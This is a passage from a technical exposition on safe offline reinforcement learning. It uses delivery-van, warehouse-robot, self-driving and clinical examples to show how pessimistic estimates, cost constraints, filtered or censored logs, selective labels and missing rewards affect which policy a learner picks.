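A defender of pessimism can reply that the learner chose to speed only because its reward was wrong, and the theory supports this up to a point. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) score each policy by the lowest starting-state value among all value functions that approximately satisfy its Bellman equation on the logged data. They then select the policy with the highest score. If the class of functions is rich enough, the usual guarantee holds relative to any well-covered policy, even if the behavior policy was much worse than that policy.

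A mostly unsafe log can therefore produce a safe policy. The unsafe trips help, because the 19 crashes are the evidence against speeding. But the log must also cover a safe alternative, and 500 trips may be too few. The penalty grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards, which is now 151 instead of 1. The lower estimates become −1.7 for speeding and −9.3 for keeping to the limit. The pessimistic learner therefore still speeds, although the plain averages favor keeping to the limit. This does not violate the guarantee, which allows a shortfall of up to twice the penalty applied to the estimate for keeping to the limit, or about 20.

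Even a correct reward can hide harm to particular people when it is averaged over everyone, so *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies existing offline methods to penalize estimated harm to individuals. Estimating that harm requires ignorability, meaning that no unrecorded factor influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes.

### What a record without accidents can prove

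A less crude calculation than the penalty starts from the crash-free trips themselves. If a harm has probability $p$ on each trip, then $n$ independent trips all pass without it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If no harm occurs in $n$ trials, its rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

The 500 slow trips without a crash are therefore compatible with a crash rate of 0.6 percent, three times the rate observed for speeding. At that rate, keeping to the speed limit would have an average reward of −0.20. The corresponding upper bound on the crash rate for speeding is about 0.29 percent, which leaves an average reward of 0.46. A pessimistic algorithm would still choose speeding until the log contained about 1,900 crash-free slow trips.

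Driving more slowly does not usually cause more crashes, but a learner that estimates each speed separately does not use this fact. A designer could build it in, much as Khan and colleagues assume that outcomes change in only one direction as a risk score rises.

The rule also shows when a clean record for the fast option would be too weak. Let $g$ be the reward gained per trip by speeding and $L$ the loss from a crash. To justify speeding, even if slow trips never crash, the log needs enough crash-free fast trips that

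$$\frac{3}{n}L<g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{3L}{g}$$

If the unsafe behavior gains 0.20 per trip and a crash loses 150, it takes 2,250 crash-free trips to rule out a crash rate high enough to cancel the gain. If a crash loses 10,000, it takes 150,000. A record of 9,500 crash-free trips would rule out only rates above about one in 3,200, so a company that makes a million trips a year could still expect around 300 crashes a year.

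The calculation also assumes that future trips resemble the recorded ones and that the company records every crash. If only 100 of the trips were on icy roads, the limit for icy roads is 3 percent, whatever happened on the other 9,400. If half of all crashes go unrecorded, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

### Safe policy improvement starts from the current policy

Some researchers use "safe" to mean that a new policy is unlikely to perform worse than a chosen standard. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy with performance below $\rho_-$ is at most $\delta$. The user chooses both numbers, and the current policy's performance is a natural choice for $\rho_-$. Their method has three steps:

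1. Use one fifth of the log to search for a promising policy.
2. On the rest of the log, use importance weights to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance.
3. Return the policy if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found."

Separate test data matter because testing two candidates on the same data can double the chance of accepting a bad one. The guarantee also assumes the environment stays the same.

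If the delivery company uses travel time as the reward, its current average is 0.89. A policy of always speeding averages 0.90 and will pass a test with enough data. A policy of always keeping to the limit averages 0.70, which makes it unsafe as Thomas and colleagues use the word, and a test with $\delta=0.05$ rejects it at least 95 percent of the time.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, obtain a similar guarantee by copying the current policy, or baseline, wherever the log is thin. For any state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ records, the new policy must satisfy

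$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true value is then at least $J(\pi_b)-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is an allowed loss that depends on the threshold. The vans would keep to the limit on 5 percent of trips, as before, if the threshold were 1,000 records, but would speed on every trip if it were 100.

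Copying can also preserve rare but dangerous habits. If drivers take a dangerous shortcut on 1 percent of trips and the threshold is 1,000 records, the new policy takes the shortcut equally often, whereas a penalty based on counts would discourage it. Laroche and colleagues also test a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. This variant lacks the original method's guarantee, but it was even more reliable in their experiments. The original guarantee also requires a lot of data. Limiting the loss to a tenth of the maximum value in a 25-square grid, with a discount factor of 0.95, takes a threshold of millions of records per pair, so in practice the threshold is a setting to tune.

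The company does not need to know its drivers' policy exactly, because it can estimate that policy from the log. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) use such an estimate as the baseline and prove a guarantee relative to the true policy.

These guarantees do not prevent unrecorded harm from increasing. At a company whose drivers speed on half their trips, the average reward is 0.80. A policy of always speeding raises the average to 0.90, which is a clear improvement by this standard, but it also doubles the number of crashes. Laroche and colleagues state that "safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning and that theirs concerns uncertainty about estimated parameters.

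### Learning with a limit on recorded costs

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm separate from reward. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a crash, and the learner solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

A common approach, the Lagrangian method, maximizes $r-\lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost $c$. It raises $\lambda$ while the estimated cost exceeds the cost limit $\kappa$ and lowers it otherwise. On the delivery road, the two speeds are equally good when $\lambda$ is 100 per crash, and keeping to the speed limit is better when $\lambda$ is higher.

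A pessimistic method must estimate reward low but cost high, because underestimating cost leads to a dangerous policy. If the company tolerates a crash on 0.1 percent of trips, speeding fails because its observed crash rate is 0.2 percent. Keeping to the speed limit also fails at first, because the upper bound on its crash rate is 0.6 percent. The log would need 3,000 crash-free slow trips to show that slow driving meets the requirement. The constraint also applies to the average crash rate across all trips, so a policy that speeds on half of them satisfies it if slow trips never end in a crash.

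*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides DSRL, the standard test for such methods. It has 38 simulated tasks in navigation, locomotion and driving, with more than 75,000 recorded runs and a cost for each step that is separate from the reward. In one group of tasks, imitating all the runs produced an average cost of 2.3 times the limit. Imitating only the runs within the limit reduced this to 0.6 times the limit, but also lowered the average reward from 0.34 to 0.27.

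Methods based on Q-learning were sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating cost. They also relabeled some high-cost runs as low-cost and raised those runs' rewards, as faulty record-keeping might. Some methods then did much worse, with lower rewards and higher costs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that adding a cost penalty to an ordinary offline method does not reliably balance reward and cost.

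#### States from which harm is still avoidable

More recent methods ask whether the learner can still avoid harm from its current state. A van may be within its lane and undamaged but moving too fast to make the next bend. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, call a state feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from there. They define

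$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is −1 in a state without cost and 25 in a state with cost. A state is feasible if this value is at most zero. Their method, FOCAL, estimates the value using logged actions. It trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce violations in the others, while keeping it close to the logged actions.

Keswani and colleagues compare FOCAL with earlier methods on 26 DSRL tasks. These are some of the results:

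| Method | Use of recorded costs | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | None | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | Adds a Lagrangian price to a method that restricts actions | 1 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the logged data to meet the cost limit | 2 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a desired reward and cost | 10 |
| CPQ | Penalizes unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 12 |
| FISOR | Separates feasible from infeasible states | 26 |
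| FOCAL | Separates feasible from infeasible states | 26 |

Nine of CPQ's twelve successes are driving tasks on which it earned less reward than the worst run in the data. FISOR and FOCAL show that an offline learner can do far better with the same unsafe logs if the logs record costs.

A policy that stays within the limit can still cause harm, because the limit allows an average of 5 or 10 units of cost per episode, depending on the task. On one navigation task, FOCAL averaged 0.65 times the limit, but its three training runs varied so much that at least one must have exceeded it.

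Feasibility estimates also need examples of harm. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) handles logs with few or no violations by learning a model of the environment and simulating how logged situations might develop. Across 17 tasks, this method was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. It became moderately less safe as the amount of unsafe data grew, probably because it partly imitates the logged behavior.

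### Removing unsafe runs before training

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) points out that cost labels for every step are easy to obtain in a simulator but hard to write down for many real tasks. It instead uses people's judgments of whether a piece of behavior was safe. *OSIL* (2026) infers costs from runs that someone has marked as undesirable.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use similar judgments to clean the log. They train a model on comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, use it to score whole runs, and imitate the runs with the best scores. To choose the cutoff, they check whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs exceeded its cost budget. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, as did policies that imitated only runs known to be within budget. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE, which use the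 cost of every step, stayed within budget on 5, 4 and 2 tasks. Policies that imitated the runs with the highest rewards exceeded the budget on all 15.

Haroon and Fleming select whole runs because avoiding a hazard can take several coordinated steps. Giving more weight to individual safe steps usually failed, even when they used the exact costs.

Their method can also certify the selected data, with at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25 percent of runs exceeded the budget. It certified the selection on only four of the 15 tasks, and the certificate does not cover the policy trained on that selection. For a simulated swimming robot, 14.5 percent of the selected runs exceeded the budget, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even a policy that imitated only runs within budget had an average cost of 37.

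#### Using safe data as a boundary

When the set of actions is finite, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* combines its policy fitted to safe data with the second learner's value estimates. The final policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is the fitted policy with a little probability added to every action, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the final policy follows it. This boundary is soft. Suppose the fitted policy gives speeding a probability of 1 percent, and a neural network trained only on slow trips wrongly estimates its value at 0.90, against 0.70 for keeping to the limit. With $\lambda=0.1$, the final policy speeds on 7 percent of trips. With $\lambda=0.05$ it speeds on 36 percent, and with $\lambda=0.02$ on more than 99 percent.

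The experiments covered a small grid with holes and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the pole task, the researchers counted an angle of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. Their policies generally kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar rewards. When the fitted policy matched the safe data poorly, the final policy became too cautious to do the task well.

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) try to rule out unsafe behavior entirely. They use one set of demonstrations that is safe but possibly slow and another that performs well but may be unsafe. Their method looks for the policy that most resembles the high-performing demonstrations while taking only state-action pairs in the support of the safe ones. In the delivery example, the software could learn from the speeding drivers which of the careful drivers' routes is quickest, without learning to speed.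 This requires knowing which drivers were careful, but not recording how unsafe each step was. Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ideal solution never enters an unsafe region. The trained policy has no such guarantee, because it relies on a classifier's estimate of which state-action pairs the safe demonstrations support.

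## When records were filtered, cut short or left incomplete

A warehouse robot can lift a crate in two ways, and its operators try each of them 1,000 times. The risky way succeeds 60 percent of the time and earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. The safe way always earns 0.8. Before training, somebody tidies the log by deleting the failed runs. With two options and 95 percent confidence, the usual penalty for a single decision gives these lower estimates:

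| Way of lifting | True average | Records left | Average in the log | Penalty | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.60 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Safe | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A pessimistic learner picks the risky way and loses 0.2 per lift on average. If the failures had stayed in the log, the lower estimate for the risky way would have been 0.55, and the learner would have picked the safe way.

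More data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong choice. With ten times as many runs, the lower estimates rise to 0.98 and 0.79. A heavier penalty doesn't really solve the problem either. It would have to be about 15 times as large to reverse the choice in the original log, which would reduce both lower estimates to about 0.1. In the bigger log, it would have to be about 46 times as large. The problem can also arise when only some of the failures are missing, since deleting five eighths of them already makes the two averages equal.

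### Why deleted failures are not just missing data

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace many biases in medical studies to one causal pattern. In its simplest form, the action and the outcome both influence whether a case enters the records:

$$\text{action}\rightarrow\text{outcome},\qquad \text{action}\rightarrow\text{recorded}\leftarrow\text{outcome}$$

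When the action and the outcome both affect whether a case is recorded, analyzing only the recorded cases creates an association between them that the action did not cause. For example, suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to smoke, because something else must have caused their illness.

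In the robot's log, whether a run is deleted depends only on its outcome, so the diagram no longer has an arrow from action to recording. The log is still biased because, as Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) explain in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, the outcome is a common effect of the action and everything else that influences it. Here, everything else amounts to luck. The risky runs still in the log all had good luck, which the safe runs didn't need.

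Hernán and colleagues also point out that this kind of error is structural, so unlike associations due to chance, it does not shrink as the sample grows. A penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ measures only the chance part of the error. In the table, the estimate for the risky way is wrong by 0.40, but its penalty is only 0.06.

The operators could have chosen their actions by tossing a coin before every lift and still ended up with the same misleading log. Randomization removes confounding, but it doesn't prevent records from being deleted afterward.

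### Which gaps can be repaired

Bareinboim and colleagues give an exact condition for when the log alone is enough. Let $A$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $R$ an indicator that equals 1 for recorded cases. Without further assumptions, the distribution of outcomes under each action can be recovered if and only if

$$R\perp Y\mid A$$

meaning that among cases with the same action, whether a case is on file has nothing to do with how it turned out. If a disk failure had destroyed 400 random risky runs, their average would still be about 0.60, and the penalty would rise from 0.05 to 0.06 to reflect the smaller sample. Pessimism handles this kind of loss correctly.

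When the condition fails, two worlds can produce the same log. In one, half of all attempts succeed, and the operators file 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. In the other, 90 percent of attempts succeed and the operators file everything. Both logs show a success rate of 90 percent. Bareinboim and colleagues prove their negative result with a construction of this kind, and neither a larger sample nor a better estimator solves the problem.

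Filtered records can sometimes still show which action is better. If outcomes are either success or failure and recording depends only on the outcome, the odds ratio between two actions stays the same. Suppose one treatment saves 80 percent of patients and another saves 60 percent, and the hospital loses the records of 90 percent of the deaths under both. Recorded survival is then 98 and 94 percent. The odds of survival are still 2.7 times as high under the better treatment, so a learner with enough data ranks the two correctly. But it needs far more data than it would with complete records, because the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, and any certificate based on the recorded survival rates is wrong. The robot's log doesn't preserve the ranking, because its rewards take three values and the operators deleted only the zeros.

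Counting attempts is an easy safeguard. If the log shows that 1,000 risky lifts began but only 600 have results, a cautious learner can treat each missing result as a zero. The average is then at least 0.60, the lower estimate is 0.55, and the learner picks the safe way. This is still pessimism, but the extra caution comes from the number of missing results, which a penalty based only on the remaining records cannot take into account.

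Data from outside the log can also fill a gap. Suppose some characteristic $c$ accounts for the link between outcomes and recording, so that $R$ and $Y$ are unrelated once $A$ and $c$ are known. Bareinboim and colleagues show that

$$P(y\mid a)=\sum_c P(y\mid a,c,R=1)\,P(c\mid a)$$

The first factor comes from the selected log and the second from a complete source, such as an admissions register. For example, a drug might save 90 percent of robust patients and 50 percent of frail ones, with equal numbers of each treated. If the log contains all the robust patients but only a fifth of the frail ones, the survival rate calculated from it is 83 percent. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives the correct rate of 70 percent.

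Hernán and colleagues describe an alternative that gives each remaining case a weight. If three of four similar patients drop out of a study, the fourth counts four times. This works only if the fourth patient resembles the other three in everything that affects both dropping out and the outcome, which can't be tested with the data at hand. Every kind of case must also have some chance of staying in the log. The robot's log has no failures left, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

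### Two ways to take a cliff out of a log

Analysts who want a learner to stay within safe data often first remove the unsafe parts. Whether the learner then avoids the danger can depend on exactly what they remove. The comparison below is an original illustration, not a published result.

A robot can reach its destination by a path along a cliff or by a detour. On the path, it arrives 90 percent of the time, for a reward of 1, and falls 10 percent of the time, for a reward of 0. The detour always gives a reward of 0.95. The log holds 1,000 trips by each route, and the analyst wants to remove any decisions the robot made at the bottom of the cliff.

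One analyst keeps the step that leads over the edge and deletes everything after it. Pessimistic value iteration then computes

$$Q(\text{start},\text{path})=0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot V(\text{cliff})$$

and since the log contains no action at the bottom of the cliff, that state gets the lowest possible value, 0. Another analyst deletes the step over the edge as well. This leaves 900 trips along the path, and all of them arrive.

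| Filter | Path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the step over the edge | 0.90 | 0.95 | Detour |
| Deletes it too | 1.00 | 0.95 | Path |

The penalties, about 0.05 for every entry in the table, do not change either choice.

After the second filter, the log covers only safe states, and a policy exists that never leaves them. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner stays safe under these conditions if the records are also faithful. The second filter broke this last condition by removing one trip in ten because of where it led, and the learner still falls on one trip in ten.

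An analyst filtering out unsafe states should therefore delete log entries that *begin* in an unsafe state and keep those that *end* in one. The Safety Gymnasium test removed every step with a cost, which may have hidden some of the danger if the cost falls on the step that enters a hazard rather than on the one after it.

Even the better filter can fail if the software treats the end of the data as harmless. Many programs give the end of an episode a value of zero. In a task where every step earns a reward of −1 until the robot arrives, zero is the highest possible value, so falling off the cliff becomes an attractive way to avoid further penalties.

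Deleting more than the fall itself is also risky. If the analyst deletes the last ten steps before each fall, those trips end at ordinary points from which other trips continued successfully. These points have plenty of records, all of them good, so they receive high values. The cut does less harm where no successful trip passes through the same point, because the log then ends a little earlier in a state that still has no records.

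Deleting every trip that ended badly has the same effect as the second filter. Haroon and Fleming's selection of whole runs carries this risk too, because when chance affects the result, some of the runs they keep will contain dangerous behavior that happened to turn out well.

### Learners that do the filtering themselves

A complete log is no protection if the learning method itself concentrates on good outcomes. The decision transformer and its relatives predict the logged action from the state and the total reward that followed, and their users then ask for a high total. If $G$ is the total reward, Bayes' rule gives the action probabilities that such a model learns:

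$$\pi(a\mid s,G=g)\;\propto\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\,P(G=g\mid s,a)$$

If a model trained on the warehouse robot's full log of 2,000 lifts is asked for a reward of 1, it chooses the risky lift every time, because no safe lift earned 1. The robot then averages 0.60. The model has correctly learned which action preceded the highest rewards, but the safe lift earns more on average, and asking for 0.8 would have selected it.

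*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies this problem for the whole family of methods in environments that involve chance. The problem would disappear if every action had one fixed result, because an action that once led to a high reward would do so again. Imitating only the most successful runs has the same flaw, whether the runs are lifts or a language model's answers.

ESPER, the paper's remedy, groups runs by what the learner did rather than how lucky it was, then conditions on the average reward of a group. For the robot, the risky lifts would form one group averaging 0.6 and the safe lifts another averaging 0.8, so asking for the higher average gives the safe lift. On several new test tasks with random outcomes, ESPER matched the requested totals much better than ordinary return-conditioned models did, and its best performance was also higher. The grouping step trains networks against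 each other, which makes it sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and it can fail if the method cannot learn a reasonably good model of the environment.

ESPER's averages are accurate only if the log includes the unlucky runs. If the failures were missing, ESPER would give the risky group an average of 1.

### Takeovers and early endings

People who supervise a machine often step in before anything bad happens, and the machine's own record stops there. Statisticians call such a record censored because it ends before the outcome is known.

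In a hypothetical example, test drivers supervise a self-driving car on a bend. Taking the bend slowly earns a reward of 0.9, taking it fast earns 1, and a crash earns 0. One run in five is on ice, but the log doesn't record this. Slow runs are safe even on ice, while fast runs on ice always end in a crash unless the driver takes over, which drivers do in time on 95 percent of those runs. Of 1,000 fast runs, 800 finish normally, 190 end in a takeover and 10 end in a crash. Without a supervisor, the fast policy would earn 0.80 on average, less than the slow policy's 0.9.

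| What the log keeps of a takeover | Average for fast runs | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The whole run, with the driver's rescue and a reward of 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The step into it, with no continuation | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The lower estimate for slow runs is 0.85, so a pessimistic learner chooses to drive slowly only with the last of these logs.

If the log leaves out runs with a takeover, only about 1 percent of the remaining fast runs were on ice, compared with 20 percent of the slow ones. Speed and ice both lead to takeovers, so the fast runs that remain were mostly on dry roads. Hernán and colleagues describe the same structure in a study of HIV treatment. Side effects and severe illness both make some patients drop out, so the treated patients who stay are less ill than average. The drug then appears to prevent AIDS even if it has no effect on the disease.

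A log that includes the supervisor's rescues gives an average of 0.99, which is accurate for a car that keeps its supervisor but not for one that drives alone.

Recording a takeover as an ending with no continuation treats it as the worst possible result. That is accurate here because every takeover prevented a crash. If half of them had been unnecessary, fast driving would be worth about 0.90, but the learner would still estimate 0.80. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, object more generally to representing missing data by a large negative reward, because the estimated value then depends on the size of the chosen number. Erring on the low side may be acceptable for a learner that must avoid crashes, but it is a poor substitute for knowing why the records stopped when the goal is to estimate what a policy is worth.

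#### When the reason for leaving can be modeled

Wang and colleagues study how to estimate a policy's value when some trajectories end early and the rest goes unrecorded. If the chance of dropping out depends only on what the log already contains, the ordinary estimate from the remaining records still approaches the true value as the data grow. If the chance also depends on the next state or reward, which the log lacks for people who drop out, the estimate can stay biased however much data there is. The two cases can't be told apart from the log alone, so deciding which applies requires knowledge of how people drop out.

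In their simulation, higher rewards made dropping out more likely. They calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for a policy's value in 250 artificial datasets of each size, with trajectories of 10 steps:

| Trajectories | Average error, uncorrected | Intervals containing the true value, uncorrected | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.60 | 90% | 96–98% |
| 1,000 | −0.61 | 82% | 93–94% |

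Doubling the data did not change the error, but it narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. The lower confidence bounds used in pessimistic learning would tighten in the same way.

The correction weights each recorded step by the inverse of the probability that it was recorded. This probability depends on rewards that are missing for the people who dropped out, so Wang and colleagues require a shadow variable, which is something recorded earlier that helps predict the missing outcome but has no further influence on dropout once the outcome is known. Without some extra information, the probabilities can be impossible to determine even if their mathematical form is known.

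The researchers applied the method to intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 72 percent of these patients lacked a complete 48-hour record because they left the unit early or died. The researchers modelled early discharge and used an earlier consciousness score as the shadow variable. On the original data, the correction changed the estimates little, such as from 5.00 to 5.12 for one learned policy, and nobody knows the true values. For a clearer test, they took 4,490 complete trajectories and removed parts of them by a known rule. The estimated value of the doctors' own policy was 1.08 on the complete data, 0.50 on the shortened data without correction and 0.99 with it. Three learned policies were also undervalued, by about 0.7 each, but the ranking of all four policies stayed the same.

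Patients who leave early are usually doing well, so these logs lose successes, while the warehouse log lost failures. The two kinds of loss break different parts of the pessimistic guarantee. When failures are missing, the lower estimate of the chosen policy's value can exceed the true value, so the hospital can't rely on it as a lower bound. When successes are missing, the estimates are too low, so the lower bound still holds. But the learner may then pass over an excellent treatment because the recoveries it produced weren't recorded, and it is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as that treatment.

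### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

In some settings the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. A court learns whether defendants commit another offense before trial only if it releases them. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A strict past rule can violate positivity, because it gives some kinds of applicant no chance of being accepted. A bank that never lends to applicants with a score below 650 has no repayment data on them, so a pessimistic learner rejects them too and never collects the data that could show whether this is a mistake. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) reports a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a deterministic past rule may leave all later rules suboptimal, whereas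 a rule that accepts every kind of applicant with some probability allows the best policy to be learned.

Wei then works out the best policy for a lender who keeps learning, in a simplified setting where all applicants look alike. A repaid loan earns $1-c$, a default loses $c$, and a rejection earns nothing. A lender who knows the repayment rate should accept applicants if that rate exceeds $c$. If the lender is still learning the rate and discounts future rewards, the best policy is more lenient the fewer outcomes the lender has seen, whereas an uncertainty penalty would make it stricter.

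This is because a loan also provides information about the repayment rate. Let $c=0.8$, and suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The average is 0.7, so a single loan loses 0.1 in expectation. But 20 loans would usually reveal the true rate. They would lose about 6 if it is 0.5, while the next thousand loans would earn about 100 if it is 0.9. A learner limited to a fixed log cannot collect this benefit, but the bank that deploys the learner can, and pessimism gives the benefit no weight.

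#### Using differences between decision-makers

Human decision-makers often act on impressions they don't record. A judge may release the defendants who seem most reliable, so released defendants behave better than detained defendants with the same file would have if released. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the differences in strictness between judges. If the court assigns cases at random, a strict judge's defendants resemble a lenient judge's, even in ways that nobody recorded.

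Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants with the same recorded features:

| Judge | Released | Released and committed no offense | Possible share of all who would commit none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 745 | 74.5–84.5% |
| Strict | 500 | 445 | 44.5–94.5% |

The last column counts all detained defendants first as offenders and then as non-offenders. Because both groups represent the same population, the true share of non-offenders must lie in both ranges, between 74.5 and 84.5 percent. The plain average from the log, 85 percent among the 1,400 defendants released, is therefore provably too high. Chen, Li and Mao prove that ranges of this kind are the tightest possible under their conditions. These require that defendants are randomly assigned to judges, that the judges differ, that the choice of judge affects the recorded label only through the decision to release, and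 that every defendant has some chance of release.

Estimating the success rate as a single number requires another assumption. With two judges, the formula divides the difference in successful releases by the difference in releases, which gives $300/400=75$ percent. This is the success rate of the additional defendants whom the lenient judge releases, but the formula applies it to everyone. Applying that rate to everyone is correct if, for example, both judges use their unrecorded impressions in the same way and differ only by a constant in how readily they release people. Chen, Li and Mao consider such restrictions often implausible.

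They tested both approaches on 10,459 loan applications with known repayment, by simulating ten loan officers and hiding the labels of the applicants they rejected. Training only on the visible labels did worst as selection became stronger, and reweighting by recorded features helped little. The method based on ranges predicted repayment better than the one based on exact formulas, even in simulations where the exact formula was valid. The researchers suggest the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate reliably.

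A pessimistic learner can use the lower end of the range directly. If a court wants at least 80 percent of released defendants to commit no offense, it would choose release based on the log's average of 85 percent, but not based on the lower end of 74.5 percent. Detention also harms people, and a reward that assigns it no penalty makes detention, the cautious choice, look better than it is. Wei notes that the log cannot show what was lost by rejecting someone, because it contains no outcome for that person.

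Some comparisons can also be settled when labels are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) make no assumption about why labels are missing. They measure accuracy by classification errors and fairness by how similar the rates of positive decisions are in two groups. When the data show that an existing algorithm's trade-off between the two is inefficient, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Finding the efficient trade-offs exactly requires assuming that labels are missing at random given the recorded features and that every kind of person has more than a minimal chance of having a label.

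### Rewards missing not at random

Sometimes only the reward is missing. A patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, for example, while later laboratory results are still recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses those measurements to recover the missing rewards. It uses the recorded part of the next state as the shadow variable, so it doesn't need a separate one.

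The method looks for a bridge function $b$ that turns next states into stand-ins for rewards. On average, it must return the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s,a,s')\mid s,a,r\big]=r$$

The warehouse robot shows how this works. Suppose the operators leave the reward blank after 360 of the 400 failed risky lifts, but a camera always records whether the crate ends up level. The recorded rewards average $600/640$, or 0.94. Among lifts with a recorded reward, the crate is level after 90 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures. The bridge function must therefore satisfy

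$$0.9\,b(\text{level})+0.1\,b(\text{tilted})=1,\qquad 0.2\,b(\text{level})+0.8\,b(\text{tilted})=0$$

which gives $b(\text{level})=8/7$ and $b(\text{tilted})=-2/7$. Of the 360 lifts with a blank reward, 72 left the crate level and 288 left it tilted. Their stand-ins add up to exactly zero, so the average over all 1,000 lifts is 0.60, as it should be.

Several assumptions make this possible:

- **The next state has no separate influence on recording.** Given the state, the action and the reward, whether the reward is on file must not depend on what happened next. An operator who skips the form on seeing a tilted crate breaks this condition.
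- **Every reward has some chance of being recorded.** The figure of 20 percent came from the 40 failures that still had a reward. If the operators had left all 400 blank, there would have been no way to calculate it.
- **The next state carries enough information about the reward.** If crates were level after 55 percent of successes and 45 percent of failures, the stand-ins would be 5.5 and −4.5, and small errors in those percentages would have large effects on the result.

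Wei and colleagues tested the method on data from 13,943 sepsis patients, with ten steps per patient. All the rewards were known, and they hid some, mostly low ones. The policy being evaluated lowers its doses after a missing reward, so its true value changes with the share of missing rewards.

| Rewards hidden | Estimate with all rewards | Estimate from recorded rewards only | Estimate with the bridge function |
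|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 4.54 | 2.99 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 5.81 | 3.39 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 7.33 | 3.81 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 11.76 | 4.98 |

Filling in the missing rewards with an ordinary regression on the recorded ones was worse than ignoring them, giving an estimate of 20.02 when 80 percent of the rewards were hidden. The regression learns the pattern in the recorded rewards and applies it to the missing ones, even if they follow a different one.

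Every estimate in the table has a standard error of about 0.03. With 80 percent of rewards hidden, the estimate from recorded rewards is off by more than 300 standard errors, and the estimate from the bridge function is off by almost 90. A penalty of two or three standard errors would make no practical difference to either. Wei and colleagues also warn that their assumptions can fail if an unrecorded factor influences which rewards go missing, and they suggest measuring how much the estimates would change if it did.

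## When an unrecorded cause influenced the decisions

A learner can draw the wrong conclusions even from a log of every patient and every outcome if the doctors acted on something they didn't write down. In the earlier example of the clammy patients, such a hidden confounder made a helpful drug look harmful. The next example has a similar structure, and its numbers make it easy to compare each policy's predicted and true survival.

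### Severity missing from the record

Half the patients in some recorded state are mildly ill and half are severely ill, but the record does not include severity.

| Condition | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment | Share the doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 90% |

Treatment helps both groups. Average survival would be 0.775 if everyone received it and 0.65 if no one did. But nine in ten treated patients are severe cases and nine in ten untreated patients are mild ones, so survival in the log is

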